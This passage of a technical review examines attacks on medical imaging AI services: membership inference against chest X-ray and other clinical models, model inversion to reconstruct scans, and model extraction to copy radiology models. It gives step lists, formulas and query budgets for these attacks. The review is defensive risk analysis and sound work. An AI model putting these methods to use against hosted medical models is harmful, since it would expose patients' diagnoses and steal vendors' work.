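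This is probably because the model has few similar examples to learn from, so its answer for an unusual scan depends more on having trained on that scan. Carlini's team had seen the same effect with photographs that didn't resemble the rest of the training set. Group size is only part of the explanation, since its correlation with risk in the audit was weak to moderate. A vendor that relies on a low average risk may therefore overlook the patients with the most sensitive diagnoses.

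### The attack on public chest X-ray models

Knolle's team also attacked two pretrained chest X-ray models from a public library, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. It assumed the attacker had no access to the training data and lacked the resources to train a model. The team used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, which other researchers had trained on a third dataset, PadChest. Such an attack can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

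The test set held 25,000 X-rays from each of the two collections. The team ran each X-ray through the target model once, then compared its result with those of 500 others chosen at random from the same batch. The AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

For the CheXpert model, every member was an X-ray from Stanford and every non-member came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, so differences between the hospitals' equipment or patients could account for some of the attack's apparent success. Knolle's team warns that the results are not directly comparable with standard evaluations, but adds that a real attacker would probably face a similar shift between members and non-members.

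That defence holds for an attacker who doesn't know where the person was treated. Someone who knows that the person had an X-ray at Stanford learns nothing from a signal that only separates Stanford from another hospital, so the attack may work less well for them. The reference model was also trained on a different source of images, PadChest, and in Carlini's experiments such reference models raised the AUC but lowered the detection rate at low false-positive rates. The 0.61 and 0.65 therefore suggest that the attack is practical with borrowed tools, but they are a poor guide to how many patients it would expose.

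### What a positive result means

Even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags if few of them were in the training data. The probability that a flagged person really was a member depends on the prior, π, which is the probability of membership before the test:

Probability of membership = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. The table shows what happens when an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% tests 10,000 people.

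| Prior | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Probability that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 92% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 99% |

Researchers often assume the 50% prior in the last row without saying so, because they test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. The prior for the example service could be much lower. Suppose the hospitals that supplied its training data had X-rayed 300,000 people, of whom 30,000 ended up in the training set. An attacker who knows that someone was among those 300,000 starts with a prior of 10%, compared with 1% for an attacker who knows only that the person lives in a region of three million people. Knowing where someone was treated can therefore help an attacker as much as using a better attack.

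The attack misses 90% of the scans that were in the training data, so a negative result only lowers a prior probability of 1% that a scan was included to about 0.9%.

The prior matters less for the most exposed patients. The 10% detection rate is an average. If the attack's AUC for a particular patient is 0.999, the same bell-curve calculation gives a detection rate of about 90% at the same false-positive rate. A positive result would then raise a prior of 1% to about 90%.

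### How reliable the tests are

Attackers also have to choose a threshold without knowing who was in the training data. Researchers often set it using the target model's own membership list, which gives them an unrealistic advantage. Jebreel and Sánchez removed that advantage by setting the threshold from reference models alone, and they attacked models trained with the usual measures against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's positive results were correct about 91% of the time on average with a membership prior of 10%, and 67% of the time with a prior of 1%. For a model that started from a pre-trained network, the figure at a 10% prior fell to 71%. These figures varied widely between target models. When the membership list was used to set the threshold, the same attack produced no false positives.

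Repeating the training also considerably changed which images the attack flagged, although the ranking of images from most to least vulnerable was steadier. An attacker therefore can't be sure that a single positive result reflects more than chance.

This work gives good reason to doubt that an attacker could reliably tell which of a group of patients were in the training data. But none of it used medical data, and its results are averages over many images, so it doesn't rule out the audit's finding that certain patients are nearly always detectable in models trained on their data. The attacker would still need to know which patients those are, and the audit used 200 models per dataset to find out. An attacker with one borrowed reference model has no comparable way to tell whether a particular target is among them.

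The audit's scores are probably somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues point out that when all the models are trained on random halves of the same dataset, their training sets overlap heavily. The models then differ less from one another than models trained on fresh patients would, so the standard deviations in the AUC formula are too small. The simplest correction is to divide each variance by one minus the fraction of the dataset used for training, which is 0.5 here. In the worked example, this raises the standard deviations from 0.5 to 0.71 and lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84.

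This correction can go too far, because some of the variation comes from chance in training rather than from which patients were in the training data. In one of the team's experiments, on census data, it pushed the average AUC below the true value. Even if the full correction is applied, an AUC of 0.99 falls only to 0.95. The bias is a reason to distrust the exact share of patients above a given score, but the most vulnerable patients would still be at risk.

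A single threshold for everyone can also produce different false-positive rates for different people. Jälkö's team shows that when the overall rate is 0.1%, the rate for some individuals can be much higher. A claim that one of those people's scans was in the training data would therefore be weaker than the overall rate implies.

### What the attacker has, and what membership adds

In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Georg Kaissis, one of the audit's senior researchers, lists three things an attacker needs: access to the model, a data point from the person, and computers running models based on similar data. The data point could come from an earlier cyberattack. A dishonest employee might also have it, and so would anyone the patient had sent the scan to.

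The attacker doesn't always need the complete record. When Knolle's team blanked out parts of the electrocardiograms and emergency-department records, the attack generally worked less well. But some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only one of the 12 electrocardiogram leads, or only basic details such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. The team did not try this with images. A newer record may also be enough, because memorisation can carry over to a patient's later records. The team found this effect in some electrocardiograms taken more than 25 years later.

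Someone who already has a patient's chest X-ray can show it to a radiologist, so learning that it was in the training data is only useful if that reveals something the image does not, and often it reveals little. For example, Knolle's team trained its mammography models only on the screening exams in EMBED, so membership in the training data shows that a woman attended breast screening at one of four hospital sites. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, membership can disclose where a patient received care, but detecting it is not in itself a privacy risk.

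The danger is greatest when everyone in the training data shares a condition that the record itself doesn't reveal, as with the immunotherapy model trained on cancer patients' blood tests. "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk," Moritz Knolle, the audit's first author, said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. A dataset's name isn't enough to judge this risk. If a tuberculosis model was trained on equal numbers of infected and healthy people, knowing only that someone was in the training data wouldn't reveal whether they were infected.

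*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. Its central argument is that if the training data covers only part of a population, a person identified by an attack can plausibly say that the matching record belongs to someone else, while if it covers everyone, membership is already known. The paper also reviews 61 combinations of attack and dataset, of which only 16 gave reliable positive results, defined as at least 95% correct with a prior of 10%. No attack met all of the paper's conditions, which also covered overfitting, the accuracy of the target model and cost.

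The paradox applies better to tables with a few columns than to scans, because many people share an age, sex and postcode but hardly anyone else has the same chest X-ray. If every patient in a dataset has cancer, a confirmed member has or had cancer, even if the dataset covers a tiny fraction of all cancer patients. One can still object that the membership test was wrong, and this objection is strong when the prior probability of membership is low.

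Their 95% standard suits cases where somebody has to prove membership, but it is less suited to cases where suspicion is enough to cause harm. Knolle gives the hypothetical example of a former cancer patient who wants supplementary insurance. The insurer hears that the patient's data was used to train a tumour model and raises the premium, and the patient may never learn why. An insurer acting on such a tip might not wait for 95% certainty. Jebreel's team acknowledges that less certain results could still give an attacker leads to investigate.

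Knolle's team estimates that its entire audit, including 200 small models for each of seven datasets as well as the larger models, would take about 900 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or a little over five weeks. This weakens the objection from Jebreel and colleagues that LiRA's 32 to 256 reference models require too much computation in most realistic situations. Imitating full-size commercial models would take more computation, but RMIA can avoid this if a suitable public model exists.

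A vendor can assess its own service by asking what an outsider would learn from confirming that a patient's scan was in the training data. If the answer is a diagnosis, the list of training patients deserves the same protection as a list of diagnoses.

### One query for the target record

The attacker needs to query the service only once about the target record. Carlini's team measured the benefit of extra queries by using mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each CIFAR-10 image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 5.6% of the members with one query, 7.5% with two and 8.4% with 18, with no further gain up to 162. In the main audit, Knolle's team averaged over 16 altered copies of each image for models trained on such copies, but the attack on the public models used one query per X-ray.

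RMIA also needs the service's answers for the comparison images. Knolle's team used 500 images, which one hospital's account in the example service could submit in less than two days at its normal peak of 300 studies a day. Jebreel's team, citing the RMIA paper, says that a number equal to 10% of the training set is enough, which would be 10,000 images here, or 34 days of queries. The attacker can reuse the same answers for each additional person. LiRA doesn't need comparison answers.

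One query can be enough to test whether a person's scan was in the training data, so a quota can limit how many people an attacker tests but can't protect any one of them. An attacker who sends 9,000 queries in 30 days from a stolen hospital account could test up to 9,000 people, and a quota of 90 queries over the same period would still allow up to 90. To protect a particular patient, the vendor has to make each answer less revealing, for example by rounding or hiding its probabilities, or use a training method such as differential privacy that limits how much one record can affect the model.

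## Reconstructing training images from a model's answers

Unlike a membership test, model inversion doesn't require the attacker to already have a scan of the person. The attacker chooses something the model can recognise, such as pneumonia or a particular face, and searches for an image that the model assigns to that category with the highest possible confidence, hoping that the image resembles the training images. Researchers have done this with faces for more than a decade. There is much less evidence that it works for medical scans, and some of the medical studies recovered something other than training images.

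### Searching for the most confident answer

*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) traces model inversion to Fredrikson, who showed that a model for predicting drug doses could leak sensitive details about the people in its training data. An attacker who knew the model's output and most of a patient's details could work out the missing detail.

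In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied the idea to face recognition and recovered recognisable faces from a model's confidence scores. Their method followed the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the model's confidence fastest. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes the attack as black-box, while *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) treats it as white-box. Both descriptions can be right, because an attacker can calculate the gradient directly from the model's parameters or, without them, estimate it from many queries.

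Changing pixels directly works badly on detailed images. A 224 × 224 X-ray has 50,176 pixels, and most ways of filling them look like static, including some that a model would confidently call pneumonia. Newer attacks therefore use an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. The attacker can download a generator or train one on public images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, used generators with a code of 512 numbers. In slightly simplified form, their search looks for the latent code z that minimises:

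L(M(G(z)), c) + λR(z)

The generator G turns a code z into an image, and the target model M produces an output for that image. The loss L for the chosen class c falls as M's confidence in c rises. R penalizes codes that tend to produce unrealistic images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose the chosen class is pneumonia, and the model gives the first generated X-ray a probability of 0.30. The loss, −ln *p*, is then 1.20. If a change to the code raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.105, and the attacker keeps the change unless it raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss. After many such steps, the attacker has a realistic X-ray to which the model assigns a very high probability of pneumonia.

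However, a sharp reconstruction is not evidence of a leak. The generator learned from public X-rays what ribs, hearts and lungs look like, so it would produce equally realistic images for a model that had memorised nothing.

### Attacks that see only the answers

A white-box attacker gets the gradient for all 512 numbers from a single calculation. A black-box attacker could estimate it by changing each number in turn, but that would take 513 queries for one step of the search, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer queries.

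An attacker can search by trial and error. The black-box version of an attack called MIRROR uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the codes that score best, mixes and alters them, and tests the results. RLB-MI uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the model's answers which changes tend to help. Even hard labels can guide a search. *Robust Privacy* describes a method by Kahla and colleagues that makes small changes to an image and uses the points where the label flips to estimate which way to move.

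SMILE, the method that Li and colleagues developed, does most of the searching on the attacker's own computer:

1. The attacker generates 2,500 faces, submits them to the target model and records the answers.
2. The attacker uses those answers to train a substitute, which is a limited form of model extraction. The substitute starts as a public face recognition model, and only its last two layers change.
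3. The attacker follows the substitute's gradients to a promising latent code, which takes no queries to the target model.
4. The attacker refines that code by trial and error with another 1,000 queries to the target model.

The attacker needs to collect the first 2,500 answers only once, so each further target takes 1,000 queries. This is why SMILE needs only about 5% of the queries that earlier black-box attacks needed.

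| Attack | One target | 10 targets | 50 targets | Time for one target from one hospital's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLB-MI | 80,000 | 800,000 | 4,000,000 | 267 days |
| MIRROR, black-box | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1,100,000 | 400 days |
| SMILE | 3,500 | 12,500 | 52,500 | 12 days |

The query counts are from Li and colleagues. The last column assumes the example hospital's normal peak of 300 queries a day. At that rate, SMILE would need 55 days to cover all 14 chest findings. Li's team tested SMILE only on faces. If it worked equally well on X-rays, a quota would have to stop attacks that take about this long.

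The attack in *PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning. Shou lists 20,000 queries for it but also mentions 40,000 training episodes, each of which needs at least two queries, so the true number could be 80,000 or more. Shou lists 40,000 queries for RLB-MI, half the figure that Li's team gives. PPO-MI's success rate was 79.7% on one collection of celebrity faces, but 44.3% and 48.5% on two others.

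Li's team used the best substitute for each test and found that SMILE's success rate ranged from 44% to 90%, depending on the target model and the generator. RLB-MI's success rate ranged from 0% to 71%, and it used about 23 times as many queries as SMILE.

In Li's tests, a reconstruction succeeded if a second model, trained on the same collection of faces, matched it to the right person, so these rates don't mean that a friend would recognise the face. Li's team noticed that the second model matched some of RLB-MI's pictures with high confidence even though they were badly distorted. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) reassessed 27 attack set-ups and found that many supposed successes did not capture what the person looked like. They behaved more like adversarial examples, which fool one model and often fool another. Published success rates therefore probably overstate how much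 these attacks reveal, even for faces.

### Why a disease is not like a face

In face recognition, each class is usually one person, so a typical image of the class identifies that person. In radiology, a class is usually a disease or finding that many patients share, so a typical image may show only its general appearance, as a textbook would.

In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) aimed to produce realistic, varied images that accurately represent each class, and tested their method on faces and chest X-rays. Each class in a face model is one person, so the images would be portraits of that person, but a class in an X-ray model could be a condition such as an enlarged heart, and the images might not match any particular patient.

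*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) reports attacks on a model that the researchers trained on 25,344 chest X-rays in 14 disease classes, or about 1,800 per class. A reconstruction could count as a success if a second model assigned it to the right disease, even if it didn't resemble any of the training X-rays in that class.

Generic images can still reveal something about the training data as a whole. For example, if every reconstructed image of a collapsed lung showed a chest drain, a competitor might guess that the vendor had trained the model mostly on patients already treated. That could embarrass the vendor without exposing any individual patient.

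The argument is weaker for very small classes. Suppose the vendor adds a rare lung disease to the model using scans from only three patients. The features those scans share could include much of the patients' own anatomy, and if there were only one patient, the typical image could be much the same as the individual one. Knolle's audit also found that rare cases were often the easiest to detect. But an image that maximises confidence might exaggerate the disease rather than reproduce the patient. The worry is reasonable but unresolved, and none of the medical studies described below tested a class this small.

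A model that matches scans to patients, perhaps to find misfiled studies, is a clearer exception. If its classes are patients, the results for faces apply to it much more directly.

### Recovering the scan just submitted

An attacker may instead want to recover a scan just sent to the service. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a chosen identity from attacks that start with the model's answer about one unknown input. The second kind threatens patients hospitals are examining now, even if their scans are not in the training data.

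An ordinary caller gains nothing by reconstructing a scan from the model's answer, because they submitted the scan and already have it. An attacker needs the answer about somebody else's scan, and might get it from a log, a results database or an authorization flaw that lets one hospital read another's results.

Attackers usually reconstruct images with an inverse network. They submit images to the model, record its answers and train the network to turn each answer back into its image. The trained network can reconstruct an image in one pass, according to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024). *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out that this method reconstructs each record separately and requires only black-box access.

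An inverse network can't recover details that the answer doesn't contain. If two patients receive the same 14 probabilities, a simple inverse network produces the same picture for both. That picture is roughly the average of all the images that would produce that answer, and it is blurred wherever those images differ.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reconstructed mammograms this way in *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data*, but their attacker had much richer information than a set of probabilities. In their scenario, two hospitals split a model, with the first layers at one hospital and the rest at the other. The attacker intercepts the intermediate output passed between them, and can also query the first hospital's layers with other mammograms to train the inverse network.

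Wu's team measured how closely the reconstructions matched the originals with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and gives identical images a score of 1. The reconstructions scored 0.999 when the team split the model after the second layer, and at least 0.984 after the sixth. The large dark areas around the breast are easy to reproduce and probably raised these scores, but details inside the breast were still visible. The result is a strong reason not to treat intermediate outputs as anonymous, but it is little guide to the risk for a service that returns only probabilities.

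The paper's abstract also mentions reconstructing clinical reports, but the experiments used tables of heart patients' details. An attacker who knew every entry except one tried to guess the missing one, such as whether the patient smoked. This is close to Fredrikson's original attack, and it doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct the text of a radiology report.

*Medical Data Under Shadow Attacks via Hybrid Model Inversion* (Azhar, Thielen and Langlotz, 2025) describes MEDUSA, an attack closer to what a cloud endpoint would face. It uses the model's final answer. The attacker doesn't have the model's parameters but knows the network's design and has enough similar images to train a substitute. The team simulated this by splitting each of six public medical collections in half, one half for the target model and the other for the attacker.

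To reconstruct a chest X-ray, MEDUSA averages the 13 X-rays in the attacker's collection whose answers are most similar to the one the attacker holds. It then adjusts this average over 500 steps, using the substitute's gradients, to bring the substitute's answer closer to the one the attacker holds. An inverse network combines the adjusted image with the attacker's answer to produce the final picture. SSIM averaged 0.70 for chest X-rays and 0.63 across all six collections, and was lowest for photographs of skin, at 0.55.

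Azhar's team presents MEDUSA as a danger to private training data, but in the main test it reconstructed scans that the target model had not seen in training. The score of 0.70 is also hard to interpret, because chest X-rays look much alike and the team did not report how similar each reconstruction was to other patients' X-rays. Fourteen probabilities hold far too little information to describe 50,176 pixels, so most of the anatomy must have come from the attacker's own images.

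Another of the team's results suggests that MEDUSA's reconstructions contain little information about disease. A model trained only on them had an AUC of 0.40 on real chest X-rays, which is worse than guessing. The same kind of model trained on the full set of real images reached 0.77.

### Two attempts to recover training scans

Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image*…, tried to reconstruct the scans used to train segmentation networks, which outline parts of the brain. They used MRI scans of 40 healthy people. In each round, they trained a segmentation network on 10 scans and an inverse network on the other 30, then tried to reconstruct the first 10.

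The results were blurred but often recognisable. With the skull removed from the images, the average SSIM was 0.73 for U-Net networks and 0.61 for SegNet networks. The same reconstructions scored about 0.50 on average against other people's scans. The original most similar to each reconstruction belonged to the right person in 30 of 40 cases for U-Net and 26 of 40 for SegNet. Scores were considerably lower when the skull was left in, as it is in an ordinary hospital scan.

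However, the researchers gave the attacker the network's internal summary of every training scan. An endpoint that returns only masks doesn't reveal these summaries, and the attacker can't calculate one without already having the scan. Subbanna's team suggests an attacker might approximate them by looking for places where the network is unusually confident, but did not try this. The inverse network would presumably work about as well on a scan that wasn't used to train the segmentation network. The study is therefore better evidence of what an internal summary reveals about a scan than of what a model retains from its training data.

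*Deep learning in medical imaging* (Forkert, Tuladhar and Wilms, 2021) reports that training data can be reconstructed but does not mention that the attacker had the internal summaries. The paper is a summary on the website of Canada's privacy commissioner, whose office funded the work.

In the University of British Columbia undergraduate report *Re-identification Risk of Medical Imaging-Based Deep Learning Models*, Lee (2025) tested whether an attacker who has only a model's parameters could reconstruct its training images. Lee trained four models to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and deliberately overfitted two of them. The attack adjusted an image generator until its pictures produced activity inside the model similar to what the parameters implied for the training images. Lee then kept the 28 pictures that seemed most likely to match real training images.

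The pictures matched the training images poorly. Of the 28 pictures, 23 came from one overfitted model, and several of those shared the same closest training image, which suggests they show a generic chest rather than 23 different patients. Lee also used a separate model to estimate age and sex from the pictures. For the 23 pictures from the overfitted model, the estimated sex agreed with the closest training image about 65% of the time, and some ages were wrong by around 30 years.

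Lee concluded that identifying a patient from these pictures would be infeasible, or at least very difficult, without outside information such as an insurer's medical records. One student project with 28 pictures can't rule out a stronger attack. But Lee's attacker had far more access than a caller to a cloud endpoint. Overfitting should also have helped the attacker, since *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists memorisation of training data as a main reason that inversion works.

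| Study | What the attacker had | What came back | SSIM | Could it identify a patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Intermediate output for a submitted scan; queries to the first layers | The submitted mammogram | 0.98 to 0.999 | Not tested |
| Subbanna and colleagues | The network's internal summaries of the training scans | Blurred brain MRI scans | 0.61 and 0.73, skull removed | Right match for 26 and 30 of 40 people |
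| Azhar and colleagues | The final answer, the network's design and similar images | Approximations of submitted scans | 0.55 to 0.70 | Not tested |
| Lee | The parameters | 28 chest X-rays that matched training images poorly | Poor | Very difficult without other records |

None of the four studies recovered an identifiable training scan from a model's final answers alone. But attack methods are still improving, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) examines adaptive attacks.

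### Embeddings, heat maps and masks

Some endpoints return far more than 14 probabilities, and the extra detail mostly describes the submitted scan. Embeddings are the greatest concern. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) reconstructed photographs from feature maps, which are grids of numbers that keep the layout of the image. The attacker's only queries to the network are one for each image in a training set. The reconstructions were closer to the originals than those from earlier methods on several measures of visual likeness, even when the researchers compressed the features or applied defences to them.

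The features don't determine every detail, so the method fills in the rest. This matters little in a photograph of a street, but in a chest X-ray an invented detail could be a nodule that the patient doesn't have. A reconstruction could therefore be accurate enough to recognise a patient but wrong about their health, which might cause them a separate harm.

The 768-number embedding in the first section's table is a single list rather than a grid, so it probably holds less information about where things are in the image, but it may still be enough to identify a person. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) considers a thief who steals a database of face embeddings, queries the encoder with public photographs to learn how to invert the embeddings, and tries to produce faces similar enough to log in as the people they belong to. An attacker who already has another scan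 of the person may not need inversion, because Bajar matched brain MRI embeddings to patients without it.

Heat maps also help an attacker reconstruct the scan they explain. Azhar and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues that produced significantly better reconstructions when it used heat maps as well as predictions. Azhar's team left heat maps out of MEDUSA because the attacker in their study had no access to the layers needed to calculate them. A service that returns a heat map with every result removes that obstacle for anyone who can read the results.

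There is less evidence about masks. Subbanna's team attacked segmentation networks but reconstructed the scans from internal summaries, not from the masks. A lung mask shows the outline of the lungs but not the texture inside them. The outline might reveal that a patient has had part of a lung removed. A mask of the whole head on a CT scan is more sensitive because its outlines, stacked slice by slice, trace the shape of the face. An attacker could use that shape without model inversion, so the vendor should protect such a mask as carefully as the scan.

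## Copying the model through its answers

In model extraction, the attacker is after the vendor's work rather than the patients' data. Much of the cost of a radiology model lies in having experts label its training images. An attacker can get labels from the model itself, one query at a time, and train a copy on them:

1. The attacker gathers scans of the kind the model reads. They need no diagnoses attached, so a public collection or a hospital's archive will do.
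2. The attacker submits some of these scans to the endpoint and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains another network to give the same answers, usually starting from a public network that has already learned from other images.
4. The attacker tests the copy on fresh scans.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) lists three common measures of a copy: accuracy, agreement and transferability. Accuracy is the share of test scans on which the copy gives the right answer. Agreement, which the paper calls fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. Suppose the target model correctly says whether pneumonia is present on 90 of 100 X-rays. A perfect imitation would have 90% accuracy and 100% agreement. Another copy might have the same accuracy but make its ten mistakes on different X-rays, which would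 reduce its agreement to 80%. Accuracy matters most to someone who wants a free product, and agreement matters most to someone who wants to predict how the target model will respond. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples made to fool the copy that also fool the target model.

A client hospital gets the material to copy the model through ordinary work. In the example service, a hospital that kept its results would have 5,000 labelled X-rays after 17 days at its normal peak rate, without sending any unusual queries.

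### Exact copies and imitations

The attack on cloud services goes back to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Some were logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and convert the sum to a probability *p*:

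ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker chooses the inputs x and sees the returned probability *p*, so only the d weights and the constant β are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for them. Copying two models on Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. When the service returned only class labels instead of probabilities, copying some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries.

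An X-ray network has millions of parameters in many layers, so attackers usually imitate its behaviour rather than recover the parameters. Its last layer, however, may be as simple as a logistic regression. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of the security of hosted models, cites work that recovered the final layers of language models built on a known public encoder.

The same could happen in radiology. Suppose the example vendor had added a single layer to an unchanged public encoder that turns each X-ray into 768 numbers. The attacker could run the encoder on their own computer, which would leave 769 unknowns for each finding. Since every answer contains all 14 probabilities, about 769 queries would supply enough equations for the whole layer. Rounded probabilities would make the equations inexact and raise the number of queries needed. If the vendor had also retrained the encoder,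 the attacker would no longer know the inputs to the last layer, and the method would fail.

### A copied model for gallbladder cancer

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation under conditions close to those of a hospital account. The attacker had 5,000 queries and received only hard labels. The target was RadFormer, a public model that stood in for a commercial product and classifies gallbladder ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. The attacker drew its queries from 15,800 frames in 64 ultrasound videos and ignored the videos' labels.

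The team's method trains the copy in two stages. A first network learns from the frames that the target model labelled. The final copy then learns from those frames and from the roughly 10,800 that the attacker never submitted. For these extra frames, the copy learns from probabilities supplied by the first network and by a running average of the copy's own earlier versions. It uses a frame only if the first network is more than 95% confident about it.

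The extra frames bring in no new information from the target model, because the attacker sends no more queries. They give the copy more varied ultrasound images to learn from, and the probabilities show which other diagnosis came close, which a hard label doesn't. This improved all five copies in the gallbladder test:

| Network used for the copy | Accuracy without extra frames | Accuracy with them | Agreement without | Agreement with |
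|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, random queries | 66.39% | 71.31% | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| ResNet50, queries chosen for variety | 71.31% | 72.95% | 68.85% | 80.33% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.67% | 70.49% | 71.31% | 72.13% |
| ViT | 62.30% | 65.57% | 67.21% | 72.13% |
| DeiT | 71.31% | 77.05% | 74.59% | 77.05% |

The original scored 90.16%. The most accurate copy was not the most faithful one, so an attacker would choose between them according to purpose.

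The extra images helped less with a second target, a model built to detect COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia on lung ultrasound. The copy's agreement with it rose slightly, from 70.59% to 71.22%, but accuracy fell from 65.97% to 63.87%. That copy recognised only a third of the COVID-19 images, compared with 83% for the original.

Raj's team makes much of the fact that its best gallbladder copy, at 77.05%, beat two radiologists, who scored 70.00% and 68.30%. The radiologists' scores come from Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Surpassing the Human Accuracy*, and the test set behind them is too small to support the claim. It has 122 images: 31 normal, 49 benign and 42 malignant, according to the dataset's own page, *Gallbladder Cancer Ultrasound (GBCU) Dataset* (2022). The copy was right on 94 of them, about nine more than the better radiologist. Each score has a margin of error of seven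 or eight points either way, even if every image counts as an independent case. They aren't independent, because the dataset has almost six images per patient, so the test set may cover only about 21 people. The copy was also the best of 11 that the team tried on this test set, which probably flatters it. (The radiologists' percentages fit 120 images better than 122, so they may not have read quite the same set.)

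The copy's lead over the radiologists also depends on which question is scored. When Basu's team counted only whether the radiologists had told cancer from no cancer, the radiologists scored 81.6% and 78.4%. The copy's reported detection and false-alarm rates imply a score of about 81% on the same question. It caught 90% of the cancers, compared with 71% and 73% for the radiologists, but raised more false alarms. The radiologists had only the images, which is not how they normally work.

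Networks trained on true diagnoses are a more informative comparison for the copy. Basu's team trained ordinary ResNet50 and Inception-v3 networks on 1,133 images with biopsy-confirmed labels, and the networks scored 76.2% and 77.9% respectively. The best copy did about as well without using any confirmed diagnoses. An attacker could therefore avoid much of the cost of labelling, although this copy still got 16 more test images wrong than the original did.

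An outsider might have less success copying the model. The query videos came from the same research group as the original model's training images, so they may resemble those images more than scans from an unrelated hospital would.

### Copying with the wrong kind of image

Attackers without medical images can try to copy a model using other pictures. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this with CheXagent, an open model that writes chest X-ray reports. They started with 500 small photographs of everyday objects and animals from the CIFAR-100 collection. CheXagent writes a report on any image it receives, but its reports on these photographs were repetitive and seldom mentioned disease, so they were poor training material for a copy.

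The team's method, ADA-STEAL, makes the reports more varied:

1. The attacker submits the photographs and trains a copy on the reports that come back.
2. An open language model writes descriptions of normal and, mostly, abnormal chest X-rays. It sees no images.
3. The attacker alters each photograph so that the copy moves towards one of these descriptions, calculating the changes from the copy's own parameters.
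4. The attacker submits the altered photographs and trains the copy on CheXagent's actual reports.

After one such change, CheXagent reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes in a photograph of a mushroom. Three rounds took 1,500 queries in all.

The team tested the copies on 3,858 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 590 from another public collection, IU X-Ray. The RadGraph scores below measure how closely the findings in each generated report, and the links between them, match those in the radiologist's report.

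| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the target | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS, a general model, before copying | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS after a simpler copying method | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS after ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| CheXagent with a general language model, before copying | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The same after a simpler copying method | 16.3 | 22.0 |
| The same after ADA-STEAL | 18.7 | 25.8 |

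The last score is 99% of the target's, but that attacker started with CheXagent's own design and replaced only the medically trained language part. Few attackers of a commercial service would start with so much of the model. The IDEFICS copies, which reached about three-quarters of the target's score, are a better guide to what such an attacker could achieve. Most of their improvement came from the simpler method, so altering the photographs helped but was not essential. The scores compare the copies with radiologists, so they don't show how closely the copies match CheXagent.

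Shen's team got worse results starting from real chest X-rays than from photographs, and attributes this to the alterations distorting the X-rays. This is a drawback of the method and doesn't show that real X-rays make poor queries. Random noise didn't work at all. The attacker in this study could submit any image, but a chest X-ray service could refuse pictures that are plainly not chest X-rays.

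Copying worked much less well with mismatched images in a demonstration by Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. The target classified microscope images of tissue from PathMNIST, part of the MedMNIST collection, and the attacker queried it with everyday photographs and images from a different tissue dataset. The target's accuracy was 85.72%, down from 93.64% because the researchers had poisoned its training data in an earlier stage. The text gives the copy's accuracy as 37.06% when trained on probabilities and 40.15% when trained on hard labels, but the table gives 34.69% and 36.32%. The table is probably correct, since the next experiment also starts from 36.32%.

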